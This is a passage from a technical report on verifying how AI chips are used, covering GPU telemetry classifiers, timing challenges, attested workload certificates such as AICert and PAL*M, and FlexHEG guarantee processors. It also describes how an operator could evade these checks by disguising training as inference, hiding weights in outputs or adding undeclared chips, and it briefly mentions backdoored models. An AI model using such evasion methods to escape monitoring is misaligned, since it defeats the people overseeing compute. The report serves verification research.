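Ansari considers adapting the existing counters the cheapest way to meter compute on the chip, but the weakest against a dishonest operator, because their designers meant them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware interfaces. He recommends them for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop stronger versions, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began in January 2027, wide coverage would arrive between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

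### Can genuine readings reveal training?

Even a verifier that knew the readings were genuine would have to infer from them what kind of work the chip was doing. Ansari cites classifiers that used measurements such as power, network traffic and memory bandwidth to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but those results came from cooperative settings.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting hidden ML training with zero-overhead telemetry*, tested a classifier on once-per-second GPU readings from NVML. Gargiulo and Kulp, who later worked on the same problem, summarise the results. The classifier examined windows of 15 to 60 seconds and reliably detected language-model training when the operator wasn't trying to hide it. Rahman and Tajdari then tried twenty families of evasion, in which the operator reorganises the training to resemble something else. They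 tested the classifier on each family after training it without that family, and its average accuracy was 98.2%.

The detection rate fell well below the average, to 42.6%, in the hardest case, where the operator knew how the classifier worked and mixed small training updates into a stream of ordinary model use. If the classifier had an independent chance in each window, it would still catch this operator within ten windows more than 99% of the time, but a disguise that works for one minute is likely to work for the next. The disguise does require the chip to spend much of its time on work that contributes nothing to the training.

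These tests concern an operator that disguises its work but reports the readings honestly. That plausibly describes a cloud customer who rents a GPU from a company that does the monitoring. An operator with its own host would not need a disguise if it could replace the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp avoid relying on the host's software by measuring the GPU's current with an external probe that the verifier would own, though someone must install and protect the probe.

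By default, Fleet Intelligence would not supply enough data for Rahman and Tajdari's method, even if the operator is honest. The agent takes a reading once a minute, so a 60-second window would contain one reading instead of sixty. The operator can set the interval to one second, and since version 1.6 the agent has reported its interval to the service.

### Timing challenges for an untrusted machine

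Monfared and colleagues, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ask what a verifier could learn without trusting the host or the GPU's own readings. They propose giving the GPU a task and timing its reply, since a GPU busy with other work should take longer. The verifier needs only its own clock and a way to check the answer, so the most hostile of their four settings assumes that both the host and the GPU's firmware may be working against it. The other three assume a host-side TEE, NVIDIA's confidential mode, or a secure host with an untrusted GPU.

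| Challenge | What the GPU has to do | What the timing reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Search for an input whose hash is below a target value | How much parallel capacity is free |
| Verifiable delay function | Perform a long chain of steps, each of which needs the previous result | Whether the GPU can work without interruption |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large random matrices | Whether the tensor cores are free |
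| Memory residency | Hash a large block of data | Whether the data are in the GPU's own memory or somewhere slower |

Matrix multiplication is the closest match to AI work. Monfared and colleagues cite analyses in which it accounts for more than 90% of the floating-point operations in language models. Its result is also easy to check. To confirm that *C* is the product of two matrices *A* and *B*, the verifier can pick a random list of numbers *r*, calculate *A*(*Br*) and compare the result with *Cr*. For square matrices with 16,384 rows, the multiplication takes about 8.8 trillion FLOP, while the check takes about 1.6 billion, roughly 1/5,500 as many.

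In a proof-of-work challenge, the GPU can only try inputs until it finds one that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average. Suppose *p* is one in a million and an idle GPU makes 100,000 attempts per second. It will take 10 seconds on average, and a GPU that uses half its capacity for other work will take 20. The time for any single round varies widely by chance. The idle GPU takes more than 20 seconds about 14% of the time, and the half-busy one finishes within 10 seconds about 39% of the time.

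The verifier therefore repeats the challenge and averages the times. Over 100 rounds, the idle GPU's average will usually be between 8 and 12 seconds and the half-busy GPU's between 16 and 24. Monfared and colleagues express the decision as a threshold. If the verifier requires an average of at least λ<sub>min</sub> completed rounds per second, it accepts the GPU when

*T̄* ≤ 1/λ<sub>min</sub>

where *T̄* is the average time per valid round, after subtracting a fixed allowance for delay. In this example, a threshold of 14 seconds would separate the two GPUs well. Each challenge contains fresh random data, so the operator can't compute the answers beforehand.

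Monfared and colleagues ran the challenges alongside realistic work, including language-model inference, and report that changes in timing and memory delays revealed meaningful patterns of use. They call the measurements heuristic indicators rather than proofs, and don't claim the method withstands every adversary. Proof of work also considerably increases power use and heat, which is one reason to prefer matrix multiplication.

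Response times have limited use for checking a declaration. A slow answer shows that the GPU was busy, but a declared training run would slow it just as much as a secret one. The method would be most informative about chips that the operator says are idle, though even there a fast answer shows only that capacity was free during the challenge. A verifier that sends a 10-second challenge every 10 minutes observes less than 2% of the day. To observe half the day, it would have to take up half of the GPU's time.

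A correct answer also doesn't identify the GPU that produced it. According to Monfared and colleagues, the matrix challenge is hard to pass on to a CPU, a smaller GPU or a remote cloud without a detectable delay. Passing it to an identical GPU in the next server would be harder to detect. The verifier could challenge every declared GPU at the same moment, so that none could answer for another, but this wouldn't help if the operator had undeclared chips.

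*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier timing-based system that tried to establish which program a GPU was running, not just how busy it was. The system was designed for NVIDIA's A100, which lacks hardware support for attesting its work. The verifier sends the GPU a small program that calculates a checksum of its own code, starting from a random challenge. The program uses all of the GPU's processing units and as many of its registers as possible. Tampering with the program either makes the checksum wrong or adds instructions that delay the answer. If the answer is correct and on time, the verified program checks the hash of the user's GPU kernel, sets up a secret key with the verifier and runs the kernel. From then on, the GPU accepts only commands authenticated with that key.

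This would give a verifier much better evidence than a utilisation figure, because it ties the GPU to known code. But the timing has to be very precise, and Ivanov and colleagues assume that the verifying program runs on the same machine as the GPU, over a link with a delay of about 500 nanoseconds. They protect that program from the operator with Intel's SGX, an older TEE for individual programs, so the verifier still has to trust part of the host's CPU. The TCB also includes the GPU driver and the CUDA runtime, which both run outside SGX. Ivanov and colleagues suggest moving both into SGX in future work, which would mean they are attested too.

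## Can attested host software vouch for a workload?

If a TEE can hold the driver and the CUDA runtime, it can also hold a program that records the work. The program hashes a job's code and data before the job starts and hashes the result when it ends, and the TEE signs the hashes. The signed hashes form a workload certificate, which ties a result, such as a trained model, to the code and data that produced it. The prover still owns the host, but the certificate is reliable if the verifier has examined the program and the prover can't change it after it starts.

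Publishing a model's code and data doesn't let outsiders easily check whether they produced its weights, as Aguirre and Millet (2024) explain in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*. Training twice with the same code and data can produce different weights, and retraining a large model is expensive. A certificate made during training could link the weights to the code and data without a second run.

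### From the hardware key to the certificate

The chain of trust behind a certificate begins with a key in the CPU. According to documentation from Verda, a cloud company, each AMD processor signs its reports with its own key, which depends partly on the chip's firmware version. AMD issues certificates to authenticate that key.

On Verda's machines, the launch measurement of the software image is a single hash covering the start-up firmware, the guest's kernel, its initial file system and the kernel's start-up options. Either this image must include the recording program, or something in the image must measure it. *EnclaveX* (2026) takes the second approach. A module in the guest's kernel measures machine-learning applications at run time, and a separate service in its own TEE releases decryption keys only to applications that pass.

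That design is meant to protect applications from administrators who have access to the confidential virtual machine. A verifier has the same concern, because those administrators would normally be the prover's staff. A launch measurement doesn't change if someone later logs in and replaces the recording program, so the image must leave the prover no way to log in with enough privileges to do this.

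A session key then connects later messages to the measured image. The software in the virtual machine creates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in the CPU's report. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026) announces a product that does something similar with the certificate for an encrypted internet connection. A customer can check that the connection ends inside the attested machine, so the operator can't simply pass on a report from a genuine machine elsewhere. The session key can sign thousands of records without a new CPU report for each one.

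The recording program must hash the inputs that the job uses. If it hashes a file on disk and the job reads the file later, the prover can change the file in between. To prevent this, the program can copy the file into protected memory, hash the copy and let the job use only that copy. When the job ends, the program combines the hashes of the code, inputs and result with the verifier's nonce and the GPU's report in a signed certificate. The signature can be traced back through the session key and the software image to the CPU.

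### AICert and Verifiable Compute

AICert is an early working system of this kind, built by the startup Mithril Security with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety. It grew out of a demonstration that Millet describes in *AICert v1.0*. Mithril had altered an open language model to spread misinformation and uploaded it to the model library Hugging Face, and standard benchmarks didn't reveal the change.

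AICert covers fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. It relies on a virtual Trusted Platform Module, a software version of the security chip that records how a computer started. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* gives the steps:

1. AICert rents a virtual machine from a cloud company. As the machine starts, the module's registers 0 to 13 record its software.
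2. AICert hashes the server's certificate into register 15, which ties the server's connection to the measured machine.
3. It hashes the job's inputs into register 14.
4. It packages the inputs and runs the job with Axolotl, a fine-tuning tool.
5. It hashes the outputs into register 8.
6. It asks the cloud company for a signed quote of all the registers and returns this to the user as a certificate.

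Anyone who receives the certificate can check the signature and the start-up measurements, then compare the input and output hashes with the files they hold.

Mithril Security lists the cloud company as a trusted party because it administers the machines and supplies the virtual module. That trust may be acceptable when a domestic regulator checks a firm that rents from Microsoft. A prover that ran its own cloud would control the module and could make it sign register values that no real job had produced. The verifier must also trust AICert's operating system, server and checking tools. The code is public, but in 2024 no third party had audited it.

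The system's makers have described its value in different ways. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier can attest that fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", but later in the same article they list detecting poisoned models and datasets as future work. The technical overview states more carefully that AICert certifies only that a particular piece of code ran on some data, and that somebody has to check the contents of both independently. The overview is right, because AICert hashes a dataset in the same way whether or not it contains examples that teach a model to misbehave on a secret cue.

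EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute, launched in December 2024 with Intel and NVIDIA, uses a CPU TEE, so the cloud company's hypervisor can fall outside the TCB. In *Verifiable Compute*, Intel vice president Anand Pashupathy explains that the product connects confidential virtual machines on Intel CPUs to NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs and keeps permanent logs for auditors. According to the launch announcement, carried by AIwire (2024), the product would create a "tamperproof record of every data object and code computed" in training and inference, and would check and enforce a company's AI policies as the work runs.

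Hedera, which operates a public ledger, says the system anchors its certificates there. The ledger entry commits to a record's contents on a given date but doesn't show that the record was true.

EQTY Lab (2025) announced that the system also ran on Blackwell GPUs and claimed a performance gain of more than 400,000 times over "conventional methods", without naming them. These accounts all come from EQTY Lab and its partners. They describe what the product is meant to do, but give a verifier little basis for judging whether its logs are complete or its recording software is sound.

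Buyers may soon receive certificates from many such vendors. OPAQUE (2026), another company in this market, has contributed a common format called TRACE to the Linux Foundation. It covers which software ran, which policies applied and which kinds of data were involved. It would let a verifier read certificates from rival products with one set of tools, but the verifier would still have to examine each product's recording software.

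### PAL\*M's proofs and their cost

PAL\*M, the system for proving facts about a provider's models, runs on an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA H100 and has the most detailed public design and measurements. Chantasantitam and colleagues require that it prevent a malicious prover from producing a false attestation, even though the prover controls the host and chooses which image to load. If the prover loads an image with a backdoor, the measurement in the CPU's quote changes and the verifier can reject it.

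The measured image contains the measuring code and the functions that train, fine-tune and test models, while datasets, models and settings come from outside. This makes the certificate informative because the verifier knows in advance what "training" means. It also limits developers, since the verifier would have to examine a new image for each new training method.

Someone other than the verifier can request the operation and receive the quote. They can pass the quote to a regulator, which can check it later without having taken part. The regulator also needs someone it trusts to confirm which dataset or model each hash belongs to.

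| Operation | What the proof ties together | Time added, dataset in protected memory | Time added, dataset on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a statistic | A dataset and a fact about it, such as the spread of word lengths | 0.02% | 74% |
| Preparing data | The raw and prepared datasets | 0.4% | 60% |
| Training a 124-million-parameter model | The dataset, model design, settings and trained model | 0.01% | 5.9% |
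| Fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters | The starting model, dataset, settings and new model | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.1% |
| Testing those models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark | The model, test questions and score | 0.9–2.6% | 8–13% |

These percentages compare each job with the same job on the same confidential machine without PAL\*M, so they exclude any slowdown from confidential mode. The paper divides the extra time by the total time with PAL\*M, which makes the slowdown look smaller. For example, it reports 42.5% for the statistic that took 74% longer.

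The gap between the last two columns comes from how PAL\*M hashes data. A dataset that fits in the TEE's protected memory needs only one hash, because nobody outside can change it afterwards. Larger datasets stay on the prover's disk, and the training program reads records from them in random order. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for every order, so the verifier couldn't compare it with a reference value. PAL\*M therefore uses a multiset hash, which multiplies together a number for each record:

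MSH = *h*(*d*<sub>1</sub> ‖ 1) × *h*(*d*<sub>2</sub> ‖ 2) × … × *h*(*d*<sub>*n*</sub> ‖ *n*)

Here *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the *i*th record, *h* turns the record and its position into a large number, and the multiplication is modulo a 2,048-bit prime. The program can read the records in any order because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. If the host delivers record 7 when the program requested record 3, one factor is wrong and the final product doesn't match. A program that reads the whole dataset three times raises each factor to the third power, so a verifier who has the dataset can also confirm the number of passes. The product does not reveal the order in which the program read the records, which can affect the finished model.

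Hashing takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, whatever the job. This adds a lot to computing the statistic, which itself takes only 4 milliseconds per record, but little to fine-tuning, which takes 200 to 380. Proofs about a model's answers also have a fixed overhead, because PAL\*M must hash the model. Hashing the 8-billion-parameter model took about 27 seconds and nearly tripled the time for the single-question test. Over a simulated chat of 50 questions, the proof added 13% to the time for that model and 4% and 7% for the two smaller ones.

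Hashing should not be an obstacle for much larger runs. If a developer trained on 15 trillion tokens in records of 1,024 tokens, hashing them at 2.44 milliseconds per record would keep one processor core busy for about 414 days, or 1,000 cores for about ten hours. Each server could hash its own share, and multiplying the results would give the hash of the whole dataset. But a certificate for the run must also be trustworthy when one of the servers is corrupt, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work.

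They checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for ways to break its guarantees. Under the model's assumptions, an attacker couldn't forge a quote, replay an old one or misreport the inputs undetected. The model treats the virtual machine and its GPU as a single trusted unit and does not cover a later change of GPU. It also assumes the CPU's keys are safe, although researchers with physical access have extracted such keys.

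*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a way to use GPUs without a TEE for differentially private training, which adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any individual in its data. Attested software on the CPU holds the model, applies every update and generates the noise. It sends the heavy calculations to an untrusted GPU and repeats a random sample of them to check the results. This removes the GPU from the TCB but gives the CPU more work.

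### How can system software test the prover's labels?

PAL\*M can label a hash as, for example, "training data" because its own functions use the data. A large developer will want to run its own code, and the verifier must then rely on the developer to say which files are the data and which are the model. Baker and colleagues outline a protocol for this case. It assumes that secure boot on every accelerator and CPU in a cluster guarantees that the cluster runs system software the verifier accepts.

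When the prover loads a job, it attaches labels in a fixed format to declare whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the model's weights, training data and user data. The code needs no label because the prover has to load it anyway. The system software then checks the labels against the code, the data in memory or both.

Suppose a company labels a job as inference and marks 140 gigabytes of memory as the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each. Inference doesn't alter a model's weights, so this memory should not change. In training, it should change after each update, and the chips should regularly combine their results in an exchange called all-reduce. If the system software detects the marked memory changing in step with such exchanges, the label is probably false. The software can also check whether the code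 has the structure expected for the type of job, such as, for training, a loop that measures an error and adjusts the weights.

The tests could run in any of three places. The system software could run them on the cluster. The verifier could run its own tests inside a TEE, which would hide their details from the prover and limit the result to a few bits. Or the system software could sign a log as part of the certificate, and the verifier could test it later on a separate cluster that both sides trust. With the last option, the verifier could apply new tests to old jobs, as long as the log contained the right data and the prover had kept it.

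Baker and colleagues reject the simpler approach of watching only what enters and leaves the cluster, which assumes that training data goes in and a trained model comes out. They reject it because the prover chooses how to encode both. Suppose the cluster in the weather example takes in satellite readings and sends out forecast maps. Its programs could generate text internally, train a language model on it and hide the finished weights in the maps. The training data would never enter the cluster, and the output would look harmless. Only evidence about the cluster's internal activity could expose the false label.

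No one knows how reliably the software could recognise a disguised workload. The prover writes the code and can arrange its memory in unusual ways, and Baker and colleagues list checking code and labels "despite any potential obfuscation" as an open research problem. An honest developer could also fail a test by using an unfamiliar training method, so the tests would need regular revision, and the verifier would have to see enough of each new method to distinguish it from evasion.

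### Why every processor has to take part

In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs with two CPUs for every eight GPUs, the protocol would have to run on all 12,500 processors. A CPU without the approved system software could send unrecorded instructions to GPUs that had it, and a GPU without the software could exchange data with its neighbours without logging the exchange. The certificates from the other processors would be genuine but describe only part of the work.

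As one remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest that the chips check one another. Before exchanging data, each chip would require a certificate, signed by the verifier, showing that the other runs the protocol. Alternatively, the CPU in charge could list every chip's identity in the workload certificate, so that an added or missing chip would be apparent. These checks establish which chips belong to the cluster at the start. To make sure nobody replaces a chip later, the cluster could encrypt its connections, the chips could challenge one another occasionally, or tamper-evident cameras could monitor the servers.

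The approved software must also stay in place between checks. Baker and colleagues propose, among other options, a hardware counter that advances with every clock cycle a chip runs without properly signed firmware. An inspector could read the counter once a year. An increase would mean that the chip had run without such firmware, and no certificate could cover what it did during that time.

Nobody has demonstrated this on a large cluster. In April 2026, Ansari judged TEEs better suited to limited checks on single GPUs than to attesting a full frontier training run, because confidential computing did not yet support several GPUs at once. Blackwell now supports this within a single server, but Ansari's judgement still holds for runs across thousands of GPUs.

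### Does the measured program still run as written?

A hash taken when a program loads identifies the program but gives no direct evidence of which instructions it then executes. A flaw in the code can let unusual input divert the program from its intended path without changing the launch measurement or the hash of any GPU kernel.

Control-flow attestation addresses this by recording the path a program takes through its code. A checker first maps every legitimate jump from one block of instructions to the next. During the run, a measuring agent logs the blocks the program enters, and the checker compares the log with the map. Researchers had developed this technique for CPUs, and *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extends it to programs that use a CPU and a GPU together. Most of the WarpGuard team works at NVIDIA.

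A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so logging each one would overwhelm its memory. NVIDIA's hardware groups threads into "warps" of 32, which normally execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard logs one thread for the whole warp, which cuts the number of records by up to a factor of 32. When threads in a warp take different branches, the hardware runs the branches in turn and WarpGuard logs one thread from each.

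It also records every kernel launch. Each record contains a counter value, a hash identifying the kernel, the number of blocks and threads, and the place in the CPU program that requested the launch. For each such place, the checker has a policy listing the allowed kernels and sizes. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of a robot that carries several vision models. An attacker could make it run a navigation model where it should run obstacle detection. Both models have approved hashes and each follows its own map correctly, so the checker can detect the substitution only from the link between the launch and the CPU program.

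This would improve on an ordinary launch log, which records only the host's requests. The team tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and other devices. WarpGuard detected a diverted GPU program and mismatches between the CPU and GPU. The paper describes the overheads as moderate on standard benchmarks and eight inference workloads. The tests did not involve a data centre GPU or a large training job.

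WarpGuard also assumes an honest owner. Its trusted computing base includes the operating system, the GPU drivers, CUDA and the measuring agent, all of which a dishonest prover would control on an ordinary server. A verifier could put them in an approved image inside a confidential virtual machine, but the paper doesn't test that arrangement. The GPU stores its records in its own memory before sending them to the CPU in batches, and Lindenmeier and colleagues concede that this protects the records only with some probability. The design excludes code generated at runtime, a serious limitation because training frameworks often create GPU kernels this way.

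Control-flow attestation checks whether a program's execution followed the program's own control-flow graph. A program that trains a forbidden model would pass this check, so the attestation is useful only after the verifier has examined and accepted the program.

### A certificate for one fine-tuning job

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 customer-service conversations for three epochs. It runs a PAL\*M-style image on one Intel server with an H100. The verifier supplies a nonce and later receives a certificate that passes every check.

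| What the certificate proves | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| The approved image ran on a genuine Intel CPU | Nobody has extracted the CPU's signing key, and a competent reviewer has examined the image |
| The image used a genuine H100 in confidential mode | The GPU in the report is the one at the other end of the image's encrypted session |
| The job began after the verifier sent the nonce | The image received the nonce before starting, and the prover couldn't predict it |
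| The starting model was the one the company named | The verifier has a reliable hash of that model |
| The job read this dataset three times | The verifier, or somebody it trusts, has hashed the same dataset |
| This routine and these settings produced the new model | The routine really trains the model, and nothing diverted it while it ran |

The assumption about the routine deserves the most attention because, as Baker and colleagues warn, code presented as training might just install weights prepared elsewhere. If the company had supplied its own routine, the certificate would accurately tie that code to the new model, but the verifier would be wrong to conclude that the conversations had shaped the model. Here the routine is part of the approved image, so the reviewer had a chance to find such a problem.

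The certificate does not show what the conversations contain. If a tenth of the records were instructions for making a weapon, the dataset hash would not reveal it. The verifier could inspect the data directly, or ask for a second proof in which an approved program scans the dataset inside the TEE and reports only the result. That proof would be only as reliable as the scanning program, which might miss material written in code words or another language.

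The certificate also does not show how the starting model was made. The company could obtain a certificate for that earlier training too, and the matching hash would link the two certificates. The history goes back only as far as the first model without a certificate. Today that would usually be the original model, because AICert and PAL\*M have not covered training at the scale it required. The company could also fine-tune the certified model again on another machine and offer customers the altered version. A customer could detect this by requiring each answer to come with a proof that includes the hash of the model that produced the answer.

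The verifier can estimate how much computing the certificate accounts for. At an average of 200 tokens per conversation, three passes total 30 million tokens. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the job needed about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its theoretical maximum would finish in about an hour. The company may have certificates for the other 23 hours of the day, or it may have restarted the server with a different image and requested no certificates.

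## Can a separate processor check what the host declares?

A recording program on the host records only the jobs that run through it. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would move the recording to a small processor that stays attached to the accelerator regardless of what software the host loads. The host would still describe the work, because only its software links a computation to a particular model and dataset. The processor would check that description against the accelerator's activity.

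The concept comes from David "davidad" Dalrymple. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), argues that governments can impose safety rules on AI only if they can be sure that no credible effort could flout them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes Dalrymple's original version, in which each chip would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself and never have to report to an authority. The chip's software would have no bugs, and its hardware would resist all tampering. Dalrymple and his three co-authors conclude that early versions couldn't achieve this. They broadened the concept to include devices that only verify what the chips did. The owners would send a verifier at least some information.

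### Guarantee processor, enclosure and interlock

The main design has three parts. A guarantee processor collects information about the accelerator's use, checks it against agreed rules and signs the result. A secure enclosure protects the accelerator and the guarantee processor from physical tampering. An interlock sits on the path that data and instructions must take into and out of the accelerator, so the guarantee processor can inspect or block them.

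Suppose a company trains its weather model on such chips. The guarantee processors record each stage of the run and combine their records into one signed claim, for example that training took less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The company can give this claim to a verifier without revealing its code, weights or exact FLOP count.

A guarantee processor could be easier to trust than an accelerator because it is smaller and its designers could publish the whole design without giving away trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen processors and comparing them with the published design. Each device could also contain processors from three manufacturers, with any two able to outvote the third, although each extra processor gives a saboteur another possible way into the device.

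But a processor simple enough to audit may be too slow for its job. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be as fast as one of the 192 processing units they count on a Blackwell chip, so that it can repeat a sample of the accelerator's work, though they say less could be workable. Even a simple processor would fail Cankaya's rule for rival states unless it was made by the side relying on it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) instead proposes a design based on passive network taps, which needs no processor that both sides trust.

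The interlock's position determines what it can observe and how fast it must work. Petrie and Aarne put an H100's data rate at about 3,000 gigabytes per second to its main memory, 900 over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. They estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's own, compared with 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe.

Some researchers favour putting the interlock in the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. A company other than the GPU maker can make this card, as Amazon does for some of its NVIDIA systems, and current cards have programmable processors and encryption hardware. However, kernel launches reach the GPU from the host CPU, and GPUs in the same server exchange results over NVLink. Neither passes through the network card, so this interlock would miss much of what the host tells the GPU to do.

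The card could check some of what the host declares by reading the accelerator's memory directly. NVIDIA allows other companies' devices to do this, but only outside confidential mode. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might be able to falsify readings that pass through several components.

An interlock in the network card gives better evidence about which chips work together. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor creates an encryption key for its outgoing data and sends that key only to the declared recipients, encrypted with their public keys. An undeclared chip then can't read the traffic. If an attacker broke into one device, though, the keys stored there would expose everything its partners sent.

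The enclosure has to keep out the device's owner, who has it in their own building. One method is to build a conductive mesh into the walls and derive the signing key from the mesh's electrical properties, so that cutting the mesh destroys the key. Cooling makes this harder, because a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts and the heat has to pass through the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They can't estimate the cost per device, which would determine whether a state could defeat the enclosures on thousands of chips.

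### Integrated, retrofitted, firmware or software?

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions to an accelerator.

| Version | What changes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | The chip or its circuit board | Best access to data, and signals that are hard to alter | Needs the manufacturer's help and years of preparation |
| Retrofitted hardware | A plug-in device, or a replacement network card or management module | Works with existing accelerators | Easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator |
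| Firmware | Code on processors that the accelerator already has | Fast to deploy, with direct access to the chip | The component's maker has to sign it, and outsiders can't easily audit it |
| Software | A program in a TEE on the host's CPU | Fastest to deploy | The operator can run other software instead |

By one rough estimate, integrated hardware would take one to four years to reach all leading chip designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. That delay is the main argument for retrofitting.

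AICert and EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute are examples of the software version, which leaves the checking on the host. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining this version with offline licensing, so that a regulator would renew an accelerator's licence only after receiving satisfactory records from the attested software. An operator could still run an unrecorded job, but would risk losing the use of its chips if its records didn't account for the time the job took.

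### Static and dynamic declarations

To check a declared job, the guarantee processor needs a compute graph, because it can't test a description such as "we trained a weather model". The graph lists the job's operations and shows which results each operation uses. A short section might read: load the weights *W* and the weather readings *X*; multiply them to get *Y*; send *Y* to chip 12. The host or the accelerator supplies the graph, and the guarantee processor checks whether it is accurate.

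With a static declaration, the developer supplies the whole graph before the job starts. The guarantee processor checks that the planned work follows the rules, then confirms that the accelerator carries out the plan. This approach suits a dense model that performs the same operations on every batch, and it lets the guarantee processor refuse a forbidden job before it begins.

Declaring a list of operations in advance doesn't suit a job whose next operation depends on the data. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and the token determines which ones, so the developer can't list those operations in advance. A declaration could instead contain the program that makes the choice, but no general method can decide what every possible program will do, a limit known as Rice's theorem. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this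 limit matters for real AI workloads.

With a dynamic declaration, the host reports each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor adds it to a log. The log needs to describe only the operations that ran, not every branch the program could have taken. However, the guarantee processor may discover a violation only after part of the forbidden work is complete. It could limit the damage by checking the log regularly, for example whenever the developer saves the model's weights.

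Both methods extend to clusters. In *flexHEG*, an undated talk, Davidad describes verifying the whole cluster's computation in advance and then having each secure processor confirm that its chip performs its assigned part. Alternatively, he says, each piece of data could carry a record of the computations that produced it.

Petrie and Aarne would focus ambitious research on dynamic logs with automatic checks. The first checks would be simple, such as counting the linked accelerators or the FLOP behind a result. Later ones might detect whether a job uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, or whether the developer ran a required safety test properly. No check of this kind can establish what someone will do with the result, because a model that searches for software flaws performs the same computation whether its owner plans to fix or exploit them.

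### Recomputing part of each operation

The guarantee processor is much slower than the accelerator, so it can't repeat every operation. It can recalculate a few randomly chosen entries in a result and compare them with the accelerator's output. Suppose the host declares that the accelerator multiplied two square matrices with 16,384 rows. The full multiplication takes about 8.8 trillion FLOP, but calculating a single entry takes only 32,768 FLOP.

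If a fraction *f* of the entries is wrong and the guarantee processor checks *k* of them, the chance of finding an error is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If the accelerator multiplied two matrices unrelated to the declared ones, nearly every entry would be wrong and one sample would probably reveal it. If only 0.1% of the entries were wrong, 100 samples would find an error about 10% of the time and 3,000 samples about 95% of the time. Checking 3,000 samples takes about 98 million FLOP, or 1/90,000 of the original work. An operator who skips declared work to free capacity for something else has to skip a lot to gain much, which makes detection easier.

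Sampling also reduces how much data the guarantee processor must read. The random-list test, which Monfared and colleagues' challenges could use, checks a whole product at once but requires reading all three matrices, about 1.6 gigabytes with 16-bit numbers. Reading them over PCIe at 128 gigabytes per second would take about 13 milliseconds, longer than the 9 milliseconds an H100 takes to do the multiplication at full speed. Checking 3,000 separate entries requires reading at most 200 megabytes.

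A correct sample shows that the accelerator produced the declared result, but not that it did nothing else. The test also depends on timing. Accelerators reuse their memory, so another kernel may overwrite the inputs a few milliseconds after the multiplication ends. If the guarantee processor reads too late, an honest operator fails the test. Making the accelerator wait for each check would avoid this but slow the training. An operator who can predict when a check will happen could pass by making the memory match the declaration only at that moment.

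A result may also depend on state inside the chip that the guarantee processor can't read or trust, such as register values. Developers often merge several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results never reach the main memory. The guarantee processor would then have to recompute the whole merged operation, which may need far more data for each sampled number. Kernels that use random numbers are similarly hard to check unless the declaration includes the generator's starting value. Petrie and Aarne want researchers to measure exactly when kernels run and when memory changes on several types of accelerator before anyone settles on a design.

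If the verifier trusts the accelerator to follow its instructions, the guarantee processor can skip recomputation and read the kernels the host sends. This is simpler, but it puts the accelerator back in the trusted computing base (TCB). It also requires an interlock on the path between the host and the accelerator. Without one, the host could show the guarantee processor one kernel and send the accelerator another.

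### How large would the log be?

Petrie and Aarne's estimate for a dynamic log assumes that each accelerator runs 10 kernels per second and that each kernel takes 1 kilobyte to describe. For 100,000 accelerators working on one job, the combined log would grow by

10 × 1 KB × 100,000 = 1 GB per second

With a million accelerators, the log would grow by 10 gigabytes per second, which reportedly exceeds the writing speed of a solid-state drive. No single guarantee processor could keep a full copy, so the processors would have to analyse the log in parts.

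Ten kernels per second is probably far too low. The language model in Asad and Grunseid's benchmark made about 185 submissions every 4.5 milliseconds, or roughly 41,000 per second, each containing at least one kernel. Training uses larger kernels, but the rate is still high. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 2.8 milliseconds on an H100 at 40% of its theoretical maximum, so a chip that did nothing else would run about 360 kernels per second.

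| Kernels per second on each chip | Log for one chip over 30 days | Combined log for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10, as Petrie and Aarne assume | 26 GB | 1 GB per second |
| 360, for large matrix multiplications alone | 0.9 TB | 36 GB per second |
| 41,000, for the language model in the benchmark | 106 TB | 4.1 TB per second |

Petrie and Aarne want each device to store months of logs. That would be easy at the lowest rate and impractical at the highest.

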